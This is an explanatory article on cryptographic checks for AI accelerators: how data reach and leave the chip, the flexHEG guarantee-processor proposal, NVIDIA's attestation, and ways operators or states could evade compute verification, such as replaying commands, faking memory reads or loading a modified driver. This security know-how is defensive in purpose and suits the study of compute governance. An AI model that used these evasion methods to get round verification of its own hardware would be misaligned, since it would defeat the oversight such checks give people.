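# Checking the inputs of AI chips and signing their outputs

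## What goes into an AI chip, what comes out, and what cryptography can check

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. An accelerator normally processes whatever data other machines place in its memory, and nothing in the result identifies the chip, model or program that produced it. Engineers and researchers in AI governance have therefore proposed placing a trusted intermediary between the accelerator and the outside world. The intermediary would check where incoming data came from and whether anyone had altered them, and sign outgoing data so that recipients could verify their origin. How much the intermediary can establish depends on what passes through the chip and what cryptography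 can prove about it.

### One request, there and back

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the user's machine encrypts it with TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic) and sends it over the internet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the question reaches the data centre. The packets are still encrypted when they pass the router at the edge of the facility. A gateway inside then decrypts them, and the internal network carries the question to the server that will answer it. Cankaya and colleagues note that unencrypted traffic inside data centres is not unusual, so the protection the user sees in the browser may end at the gateway, before the question reaches the accelerator.

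In the server, an ordinary processor (the CPU) converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for fragments of words, and copies them to the accelerator. The accelerator's memory already holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, which the CPU loaded when the service started. The CPU then submits commands, each of which launches a kernel, a small program for one step of the calculation, such as a single matrix multiplication. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) built a bare imitation of a language model with 36 layers, and every round of new tokens took about 181 launches. After each round, the CPU reads back the chosen token, and the loop begins again with that token added to the input. The answer returns by the same route as the question, often one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of formatting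 around each token.

A model too large for one accelerator runs on several, which exchange partial results within every round. Training has its own inputs, which are the text or images the model learns from and the corrections to the weights that accelerators send one another. The speeds in the table below come from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Except for the network card's speed, they are for the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, and later chips are faster.

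| Link | What crosses it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the standard connection between the CPU and the accelerator | Prompts, weights and commands going in; answers coming out | 128 GB/s |
| NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators | Partial results of a model that several chips share | 900 GB/s |
| Network card, the server's connection to other servers | Requests, training data, messages between accelerators in different servers | up to 100 GB/s |
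| Connection to the accelerator's own memory | Everything the chip computes on | about 3,000 GB/s |

An intermediary close to the chip sees more than one at the network card, and it has to work many times faster.

A person who controls the server can access nearly all of this traffic. Asad and Grunseid point out that prompts, generated tokens and weights are unencrypted in the server's memory and on its links during inference, which leaves them accessible to the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) and anyone with physical access. Newer hardware can protect some of this data. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 in its protected mode encrypts and authenticates PCIe transfers but leaves NVLink and the accelerator's memory exposed, and the next generation adds protection for both.

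### Origin, integrity, freshness and truth

Someone in control of one of these links could swap the user's prompt, alter the weights, resend yesterday's command or return a cheaper model's answer. A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the others, because there are four separate things to check: who sent the data, whether anyone altered them on the way, whether they are fresh or replayed, and whether they are true or safe to act on.

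Replay is the easiest to overlook. If a user asks a chatbot with access to a shop account to reorder a product, and an attacker records the message and sends it again the next day, the second copy is unaltered and was written by the right person, but nobody placed that second order. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware version of the problem in the H100's protected mode. The driver on the CPU encrypts the content of its commands to the chip's control processor but leaves the pointers that track positions in the command queue unencrypted. An attacker on the host could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands without altering the protected commands themselves.

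Cryptography cannot check whether data are true or safe. A customer can sign a false statement, and a request for help with a crime can arrive authentic, unaltered and fresh. Authentic data can also be passed off as something else. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who must stay under a limit on training computation and who feeds the results of an earlier, uncounted run into a new one as if they were ordinary outside data. At most, cryptography can tie the data to someone who vouches for them, such as an auditor who inspected the file and published its fingerprint. The recipient then relies on the auditor's judgement instead of the sender's word, which may be a large improvement.

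Cryptography can show only that data came from someone who holds a particular key. If a thief copies the key, the thief's data will pass every check too.

### The tools and what each one does

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same value. In the request example, a developer could publish the hash of the model's weights, and the server could hash the file it has loaded and compare the two. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. Anyone can compute a hash because it requires no key, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash will pass the check.

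A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key K that the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches a tag t = MAC(K, m) to the message m, and the receiver computes the tag again and compares. Without K, an attacker cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message. On the H100, the driver can protect commands to the chip's security processor with HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, and the security processor checks the tag before it executes a command. Gu and colleagues and many other engineers call this "signing" a command, but the tag is not a digital signature. Because both sides hold K, either could have made the tag, so it cannot prove to a third party which of them did.

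Authenticated encryption hides the message and tags it in one operation. The common form is AES-GCM, which protects PCIe transfers between the CPU and an NVIDIA accelerator in protected mode. The AES cipher turns the key, a number N and a running counter i into a stream of unpredictable bits, and the sender combines each block of the message P with that stream:

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

Here ⊕ stands for bitwise addition (exclusive or), and a tag over the result reveals any change. N is a nonce, a number that the sender must use only once. If the sender encrypts two prompts P and P′ with the same key and nonce, the streams are identical. An eavesdropper can then add the two ciphertexts to cancel the streams and get P ⊕ P′, from which both prompts may be easy to recover. Reuse also leaks secret material used to compute the tags, which can let an attacker forge them. Petrie and Aarne warn against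 reusing a nonce even once.

The nonce can also show that a message is fresh. Gu and colleagues explain that both ends of each channel on the H100 keep a counter and raise it after every message, so if an attacker resends a recorded ciphertext, the counter no longer matches and the tag fails. Where two parties have no running channel, the one who wants assurance sends a new random nonce and accepts only a reply that includes it under a valid tag or signature, since nobody could have prepared that reply in advance.

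All of this requires the two ends to share a key, but the user's machine and the gateway start without one. They solve this with a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature s on a message m, but anyone can check it by running Verify(public key, m, s). When the user's machine opens the connection, the two agree on a temporary shared key, and the gateway signs part of that exchange. By checking the signature, the user's machine confirms that it shares the temporary key with the owner of a particular public key and not with somebody in between.

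The person checking a signature also needs evidence that the public key belongs to the chatbot's operator. Another party can provide it by signing a statement called a certificate. That party's own key may need a certificate from a third party, and so on, forming a certificate chain. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key or piece of hardware that the person checking accepts without further proof. Browsers come with a list of such roots. For an accelerator, the chip maker burns a unique key into each device and issues a certificate for it under the maker's own root. Gu and colleagues describe a precaution in NVIDIA's procedure: the software that checks a GPU discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own local copy, because a compromised driver could supply a chain that ends at the attacker's root. Every verification in such a system depends on which root is chosen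 and who controls its private key.

### Why a shared key does not convince a third party

Public-key operations are slow, so systems typically use them to set up a connection and then protect most of the traffic with a shared key. Relying on a shared key makes it harder to prove to someone outside the connection which side sent a message.

Suppose the user says that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, and the operator denies it. The user shows a court the recorded session, with a valid tag on every message. But the user's machine held the same key K as the gateway and could have computed a valid tag for any text, so the court cannot tell a real answer from an invented one. To check the tags, the court would need K, which would let it forge messages too. If the operator had signed the answer with a private key, the court would need only the public key to check the signature, and neither the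 user nor the court could have made it. The operator could still claim that somebody had stolen the private key, which is one reason so much of the dispute over these designs is about protecting keys.

The same weakness turns up between machines. Accelerators often send one piece of data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol in which each protected device uses a single shared key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one recipient and extracts that key can read everything the source sends under it, and can also impersonate the source to all the other recipients. Their remedy is for the source to sign, from time to time, a hash of the hashes of what it has sent so far:

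Sign(private key, H(H(m₁), H(m₂), …, H(mₙ)))

One slow signing operation then covers many messages sent at high speed. A forged message will not match the next signature, so the recipients will discover it, but they may already have used it. They also need a rule for packets the network drops, or ordinary losses would look like fraud.

### Attestation

A user with an authentic connection to the right company still doesn't know what software will handle the prompt. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity and the software loaded on it. As Asad and Grunseid describe it, the hardware hashes the software at launch and signs the result with a key whose certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root of trust. A program acting for the user compares the hashes with those of software the user has approved, and sends the prompt only if they match. The software usually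 runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operator, because otherwise the operator could change the software after it was verified.

Model owners use the same procedure to protect their weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only after the receiving machine passes attestation.

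The hashes in an attestation describe the software only as it was at launch. Approved software can still have flaws, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its design does not address. Attestation also does not cover any particular prompt or answer. For that, the attested program would have to sign its outputs, and someone would have to decide what the signature covers.

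### Who wants the checks, and against whom

Commercial demand comes from firms that run models on other people's machines. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner fears that the hardware's operator will copy the weights, the customer fears that the owner and the operator will read confidential data, and the operator fears that a tenant's program will attack the host. Developers also want protection from intruders and rogue employees. This protection has little room for error, because one compromised machine may be enough to leak an entire model.

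A regulator faces a different opponent, the developer who owns or rents the machines and knows them best. Petrie and Aarne imagine a company that reports using 80 per cent of its data centre to answer customers and 20 per cent for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. They compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. They think fear of whistleblowers would keep most such schemes small.

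The hardest case is states that would limit AI development only if their rivals did the same. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that no existing institution has the trust of all the major powers, and that hardware might fill the gap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years, using narrow-purpose checking devices in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides have verified. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes less trust between the prover, who owns the machines and makes claims about their use, and the verifier, who demands evidence. It assumes that each may be a government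 in league with all its domestic companies. It also assumes that the verifier, like the prover, may be dishonest and may use the checking equipment to steal the prover's weights and code, so an intermediary between them has to withstand attacks from both.

How strong the protection must be depends on whether the attacker minds being detected. A covert adversary cheats only if likely to escape detection. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and says that deterrence works when the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If cheating would gain 10 units and exposure would lose 100, any probability of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. Repeated attempts are riskier still, since a cheater who faces a 10 per cent risk at each of 20 independent attempts has only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰)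 of never being detected. Random checks and tamper-evident casings may therefore be enough against a covert adversary.

An overt adversary does not mind if others detect its tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state that openly abandons a treaty could assign thousands of specialists to remove the controls from its chips. The other parties would learn nothing new from proof that it had done so. The hardware therefore has to disable itself before the adversary gets through, which is far harder to build than hardware that only reveals tampering.

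Most proposals for verification assume the covert case, in which the risk of being caught deters cheating. There are reasons to doubt this assumption. Cankaya concedes that a mismatched hash may come from fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. A cheater who can blame a malfunction faces a smaller penalty, but a verifier who treats every fault as a breach will soon wreck the agreement. Attackers can also practice in secret on a copy of the equipment until their method works reliably, which lowers the chance of detection at each attempt. Deterrence seems realistic for a company under a regulator with inspectors and fines. It is much less certain between rival powers, because the gain from a hidden lead in AI could be enormous and no court sets the penalty for being caught.

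### Three answers and four disputes

Three approaches differ in what does the checking and signing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want to seal a small, openly auditable guarantee processor in an enclosure with the accelerator. In their most robust design, all data pass through an interlock that this processor controls. NVIDIA relies on the keys, encryption and attestation that the makers of the CPU and the accelerator build into their chips. Cankaya would leave the chips as they are, use network taps to record hashes of their traffic, and later recompute a random sample of the work to check whether the reported outputs are right.

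The disagreement is over four questions. Can anyone tell where data came from if it arrives from a machine nobody checks? What can the recipient of a signed output safely conclude from the signature? Will the signing keys, and the hardware around them, withstand an attacker who owns the building? Can the checks keep up with the traffic at a price operators will pay?

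## The case for a separate processor on the chip's data path

A government that wants evidence about another country's AI chips has little reason to trust records that the chips themselves produce. The company that designs an accelerator keeps most of the design secret, and the chip is too complex for an outsider to rule out a backdoor. The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal relies instead on the small, auditable guarantee processor and its interlock. If the interlock is the only way in and out, inspectors can find out what went in and what came out without trusting anything inside the accelerator. Aarne and Petrie write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that the idea's most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

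### From automatic enforcement to claims that others can check

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, developed the original concept. In his version, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, each chip would enforce a set of rules that several governments had agreed on. Its software would have no bugs, and nobody could tamper with it. The chip would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict later rules, so that no update could make the chips report on their owners.

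In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) defined a flexHEG by a set of requirements, the first being that the owner can be confident the device will not help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality. He contrasted such a device with Intel's Management Engine, a closed processor inside many Intel CPUs. As evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible, he cited HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017.

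Two documents from August 2024 turned the concept into an engineering proposal. One, a short memo titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that nobody have a technically viable way to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Its example of an interlock was a gate that let instructions reach the accelerator only through the guarantee processor.

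In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a processor that would check the source and content of data entering an AI accelerator, sign and encrypt outgoing data, and block anything that was not supposed to leave. They preferred a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a processor built into a closed accelerator, and because several types of accelerator could use the same chip. They acknowledged that somebody could intercept accelerators before the factory attached the guarantee processors and use them without restrictions. To prevent this, the maker could pair the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator would not run without the processor.

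By April 2025 the same four people had given up parts of the original vision. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, since the same search for software vulnerabilities can help someone repair them or exploit them. They also thought that nobody could justify complete trust in a technology before it was widely used. Early devices would therefore need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The new version made enforcement optional. The main alternative was verification, in which the owner shows others a signed claim about what the chip has done. This makes signatures much more important than in the original concept, because verification is of little use unless outsiders can rely on what the chip signs.

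### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The interlock carries the traffic. In its fullest form, it contains a buffer that holds data briefly and encryption hardware for the links to other devices. The guarantee processor supervises the traffic by reading from the buffer, managing the keys and controlling whether data may continue. It does not have to handle every byte, so it can be much slower than the link. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version that is easier to build, in which the processor can read the buffer but the interlock does no encryption. The drawback is that some other component would then hold the keys that identify each device.

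A guarantee processor's measurements are harder to fake if it sits on the data path. If it sat in a spare slot of the server and requested copies of the accelerator's data, an attacker who controlled the connection could send it harmless copies while the accelerator worked on something else. An interlock handles the data that the accelerator will actually use, so the attacker can't substitute harmless data without also changing what the accelerator receives. Unlike a passive sensor, an interlock can also stop the traffic.

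All of this depends on a guarantee processor that rivals can trust. It needs secure storage for its private key, a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and protection against an operator reinstalling old, flawed firmware (the low-level software built into a device). Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from existing open designs such as OpenTitan. Auditors could compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The builders could also use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, because their regular structure makes hidden additions easier to spot.

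Another option is to buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the answer that at least two return. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to forge an approval. With only two processors, one dishonest manufacturer could halt the accelerator by making its processor return a different answer. Voting does not protect against a flaw in the instructions that all three run.

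### Where to put the interlock

Petrie and Aarne consider four positions, from the accelerator's own die out to the network.

| Position | What passes through it | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's own die | Data entering or leaving the computing circuits | Signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter without tools such as a focused ion beam | The maker must redesign the chip, and outsiders cannot easily audit part of a proprietary die |
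| On a chiplet, a small separate chip beside the die | Data entering or leaving the die | The audited part can be a design of its own | Space is very tight, and the maker must still build it in |
| In the accelerator's memory | Weights and intermediate results | All leading accelerators need this memory, which is simpler than the accelerator | Present memory has little or no programmable computing, and the traffic is the heaviest of all |
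| In a network relay or switch | Data crossing the network | Other firms can build it and fit it to existing servers | It misses whatever does not cross the network |

The chip's die or its memory seems the most secure place for the processor. A processor in memory could take snapshots of a model during training and recompute small pieces of the work there. This might one day be practical, because Samsung and SK Hynix, two large memory makers, are trying to add computing circuits to memory for efficiency. However, outsiders cannot build a processor into the die or the memory without the manufacturers' help.

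Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the network card. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware that runs at the full speed of the link. They can read the accelerator's memory directly, without going through the CPU's software. Most importantly, a data-centre operator can replace the card with one from another company. Amazon is doing this in its version of the NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100.

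Amazon's Nitro system is the precedent cited for this design. Amazon moves security-sensitive operations from the server's CPU to its own Nitro Card, which separates different customers' virtual machines. This is good evidence that a network card can enforce a security boundary in commercial service. It is weaker evidence that rivals could trust such a card, because Amazon designs the cards, owns the buildings and chooses the staff. A flexHEG card would have to resist the owner of the building, which Nitro was not built to do.

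### How one device identifies another

An interlock can detect that data have arrived, but it must also identify the sender. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure called encrypted cluster formation, which the devices run before a job starts. Suppose accelerator A will send data to accelerators B and C, and each of the three has its own guarantee processor.

1. The operator declares a graph of the connections, here A→B and A→C, using a unique identifier for each device.
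2. A's guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which A will send data.
3. It looks up their public keys. In the centralised version it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a certificate approving the connections and may limit their bandwidth or duration. In the decentralised version it uses a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key, K_A, and loads it into the encryption hardware on A's output.
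5. It encrypts K_A once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each of them the result.
6. B and C decrypt K_A with their private keys. They may also check that the authority has approved A as a sender.
7. They load K_A into the decryption hardware on their inputs.

From then on, A protects everything it sends with AES-GCM under K_A. When a message arrives with a valid tag under that key, B attributes it to A, because only A, B and C hold K_A and the guarantee processors in B and C use it only to decrypt. An outsider who inserts a message into the cable cannot produce a valid tag, and an accelerator that is not in the graph cannot read the data. The operator therefore cannot secretly add a fourth accelerator to the job.

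Step 5 doesn't let B verify that the session key came from A. Anyone can encrypt a key with B's public key, so another device could claim to be A and send B its own session key. The approval certificate prevents this only if it is tied to that session key. An implementation would need A to sign the encrypted key, together with B's identity and a fresh random number from B. This is standard practice and adds only one slow operation per connection, but the seven steps don't include it.

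Who supplies the table of public keys matters as much as the procedure. If the accelerator's manufacturer supplies it, as NVIDIA already does for some checks of its devices, every recipient has to trust the manufacturer not to list a fake device. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them. The advantage of a central authority is that it would learn the layout of every cluster before work began, but it would also hold a list of everyone's computing projects, which some states would regard as an unacceptable leak.

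Some switches add up partial results as the data pass through, which speeds up training. A switch cannot do this with ordinary encrypted data, so each such switch would have to become a flexHEG device itself, able to decrypt what it receives and encrypt the result under its own key.

### The cost of sharing one key

Sharing K_A among 100 recipients lets A encrypt one gigabyte of results once, instead of encrypting them 100 times under separate keys. The drawback, described earlier, is that anyone who breaks into B can impersonate A to C.

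Petrie and Aarne propose that A occasionally sign the accumulated hashes, which works because B does not have A's private key. The longer the interval between signatures, the more harm a forger can do before C notices. At 100 gigabytes per second, signing once a second would leave up to 100 gigabytes unconfirmed. C could limit the damage by waiting for A's signature before signing any results that depend on those data, although the accelerator would already have computed on them.

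A signature that does not match the received data shows that something went wrong, but not which recipient leaked the key, since every recipient in the group holds the same one. Investigators would have to examine every device. For a cluster of thousands of accelerators, smaller groups with separate keys might be a sensible compromise, though they would require more encryption.

### Does the output follow from the inputs?

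The interlock can authenticate the traffic into and out of an accelerator, but this does not prove what the accelerator computed. A different model, already in the accelerator's memory, could have produced the recorded answer to a recorded prompt. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to close this gap. Auditors could inspect detailed logs, but that reveals trade secrets. Software could classify a job from its power use and traffic, but it makes mistakes. Developers could be allowed to reach the hardware only through approved software, which would limit what they can build. For ambitious research, Petrie and Aarne recommend that the developer declare every operation and the guarantee processor check the declarations.

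A declaration might read "multiply block W by block X and store the result in block Y". Together the declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each piece of data came from earlier ones. For a simple model, the developer could supply the whole graph in advance. But many recent models send each token through only some of their parts, which vary with the token, so the software has to declare operations as they happen.

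The guarantee processor then recomputes a random sample of each result. Matrix multiplication suits this well because each number in the result depends on only one row of W and one column of X:

y_ij = Σ_k w_ik x_kj

If each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, the full product takes about 1.1 trillion operations, and one entry takes about 16,000. Suppose a fraction f of the entries is wrong and the processor checks s of them at random. The chance that it misses them all is

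P(miss) = (1 − f)^s

If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. Substituting another model would change nearly every entry, so even a few checks would expose it. A single well-chosen change among 67 million entries would almost certainly go undetected. But an attacker who kept cheating, altering one entry in each of a million multiplications, would have only about a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection if 300 random entries were checked in each.

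Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, the repeated units that do most of its calculation. That would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, or half a per cent, which is a lot for a processor meant to be small and simple. Even on the older H100, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, that share would be about 10 trillion operations a second. Petrie and Aarne say a slower processor could be workable, and the arithmetic above supports this, since 300 checks take only about 1/220,000 of the work of the full multiplication. Some other operations do not divide so neatly into independent pieces, and checking them would take more computation.

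Getting the numbers to check is harder. A guarantee processor on the network card has to read W, X and Y from the accelerator's memory before the next operation overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify these reads, because they travel through other components of the server. NVIDIA's protected mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory this way, so NVIDIA might have to change it. The black-box argument no longer holds here. The network card can observe the traffic crossing it without trusting the accelerator, but it can check the calculation only if the server passes on accurate copies of the memory. Petrie and Aarne leave open how far an attacker could falsify the compute graph by faking the reads alone, and whether a processor in the memory or on the die would be much safer.

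The record of operations can also become very large. They estimate that each accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes one kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce a gigabyte of records every second. The figure may be far higher for a chatbot. Asad and Grunseid counted about 181 kernel launches per round of tokens, so even one round a second would be about 18 times the estimated rate. Developers could describe many launches in one declaration, but no single device could store the full record of a large cluster. The guarantee processors would have to summarise it as they went along, for example by passing on the total computation behind each result.

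Summaries also protect secrets. The guarantee processors could combine their detailed records into a signed statement that a model with a given hash took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the method. The statement's reliability depends on the checks behind it and the firmware that ran them.

### Who may change the firmware

Whoever can replace the guarantee processor's firmware can make it sign anything. On an ordinary device, the manufacturer alone approves updates. Petrie and Aarne would instead require approval from k of n parties, which might be governments. The device stores a list of n public keys. When an update F arrives, the device computes its hash and counts how many different parties have signed it:

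accept F if at least k of the n parties have a valid signature on H(F)

The device ignores duplicate signatures, so no party can vote twice. With five governments and k = 3, any three can change the firmware and any three can block a change. Raising k to 4 makes it harder to impose a new rule, but any two governments can then block an urgent security fix. In general, any n − k + 1 of the n parties can block an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for adjusting a limit within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of parties or the threshold, so a current majority could prevent a future majority from making changes.

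Voluntary updates are enough if owners use the device only to prove things to others, because the signed claim can include the version of the rules that the device checked. They are not enough for enforcement, since an owner could refuse the new firmware. To enforce updates, the device could require a new licence every three months, for instance, and stop the accelerator if the licence had expired or required newer firmware. Owners could deliver the licence by any route, so the machines would not need an internet connection.

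Whoever can withhold licences can switch off another country's chips. As a safeguard, designers could include a permanent minimal version of the rules that every owner may return to. But nobody could fix a flaw in that version without the owners' cooperation. Dalrymple's stronger safeguard, rules that limit all future rules, would need a formal definition of terms such as "backdoor" and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the first day. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible for early devices. For now, the protection against abuse is the difficulty of getting k governments to agree to it.

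### Prototypes and unfinished work

No complete flexHEG system existed when Petrie and Aarne published their design. They set out four development projects, covering a tamper-evident enclosure, the guarantee processor, the compute graph and the automatic checks. By their estimates, these projects would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the parts. They estimate that the whole effort would cost 10 to 100 million dollars. Many of the components already exist separately, including encryption hardware and open processor designs. The compute graph is the least mature part, and the most ambitious claims about outputs depend on it.

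The 2024 memo was more optimistic, predicting that a consolidated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A proof of concept was already under way. According to the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues, it used off-the-shelf components and open-source hardware and software, and cost less than 5,000 dollars per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use, but they report no results. Such measurements could help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but they do not test an interlock, because the sensor is not on the data path.

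Money for further builds has come mainly from philanthropists. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round, held on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, for feasibility research. Tallinn also provided 500,000 dollars in 2024 for prototyping by a company called Saturn Data, according to Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs*, an entry in a catalogue of grants. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* announced another 2 to 10 million dollars for a wider range of designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, and for attempts to break them. These grants show that funders take the idea seriously, but not that it works. A persuasive demonstration would put an interlock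 in front of a current accelerator, run a normal workload and let a skilled outside team try to get data past the interlock.

### Manufacturers, operators and the traffic that avoids the network card

Replacing the network card reduces the need for help from accelerator makers but does not remove it. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that installing any flexHEG component in large data centres would take substantial cooperation from whoever normally manages that component. The largest cloud companies already have their own network hardware and encryption, which would be costly to replace. Replacing the module that monitors a server's temperature and power would be less disruptive, because operators can swap it easily. But that module is not on the main data path, so it lacks the main advantage of an interlock.

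Proponents reply that companies and governments will want much of this hardware for other reasons. Petrie and colleagues expect demand from developers who fear theft of their weights, and suggest that governments add tamper protection and attestation to export rules and to the standards for chips they buy. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also cites the need for reliable safety tests, since outsiders cannot easily confirm that a published result came from the model in question or that nobody changed the model afterwards. These are plausible reasons to buy better security, but weaker reasons to buy an open processor that is accountable to foreign governments, because a company worried about theft may be content with protection that it or its supplier controls.

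A more basic problem is that some traffic in the machines Petrie and Aarne describe bypasses the network card. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 exchange data over NVLink, through switches inside the rack, so a job that fits in one rack could run without any of those exchanges passing through a network card. Cards on the back-end network connect the rack to other racks, while a separate front-end network carries internet traffic and stored weights, and a third network is used for monitoring. If only the back-end cards contained interlocks, a user's prompt could arrive and the answer could leave without passing through any of them.

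Part of the remedy is to enclose more hardware, and Petrie and Aarne allow for an enclosure around several accelerators or a whole rack. If a sealed enclosure surrounds the rack and an interlock guards every connection through its wall, then NVLink is inside the enclosure and all data entering or leaving passes through an interlock. The interlocks could still authenticate all the rack's inputs and sign all its outputs. But their signatures would cover 72 accelerators and their CPUs as a single unit, without direct evidence of which chip did what, and the check on the computation would depend even more on memory reads that an attacker might falsify. Moving the interlock onto each die or into its memory would provide that evidence, but only the manufacturers could build it.

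## The case for the chip maker's own attestation

NVIDIA already builds security checks into its accelerator dies. Its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations support a protected mode, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. In this mode, the chip proves its identity, encrypts its traffic with the CPU and takes its work from software in an isolated part of that CPU. Together, the software and the chip's security circuits can act as the intermediary. A company whose CPUs support the mode can turn it on without rewriting its models, whereas a flexHEG would need years of development.

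The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a joint project with the company Mithril Security, argued for this route early. The two organisations thought that many governance measures could run on widely deployed hardware. That would answer the complaint that rules on computing can be enforced only through intrusive surveillance, if at all.

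### How the machine identifies itself

The accelerator cannot do this alone. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's protected mode needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the operator never has. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set out the company's account of the procedure, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed many of the details:

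1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses, where only a security processor on the chip can use it.
2. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It combines its fused secret with hashes of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key.
3. The virtual machine starts. The NVIDIA driver inside it agrees on a shared secret with the chip's firmware through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a secret over a line that others can read. From this secret, both sides derive separate keys for the different channels, 44 in total on an H100.
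4. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip returns a report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, mostly hashes, signed with the attestation key. The CPU signs its own report on the software in the virtual machine.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the firmware.
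6. If everything matches, the driver can mark the chip as ready, and programs may run.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields in the attestation result for whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, and which driver and firmware versions the machine reported. A recipient can therefore reject a genuine chip whose firmware is out of date.

Users need the CPU's report as well as the accelerator's. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the accelerator still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the accelerator measures its own firmware, including the part that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. Only the CPU's report on the virtual machine can reveal such a change, and only if its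 measurements include the driver. The driver holds the keys to the encrypted channel, so a user who checked only the accelerator's report could send secrets to a genuine chip through a driver that copied them.

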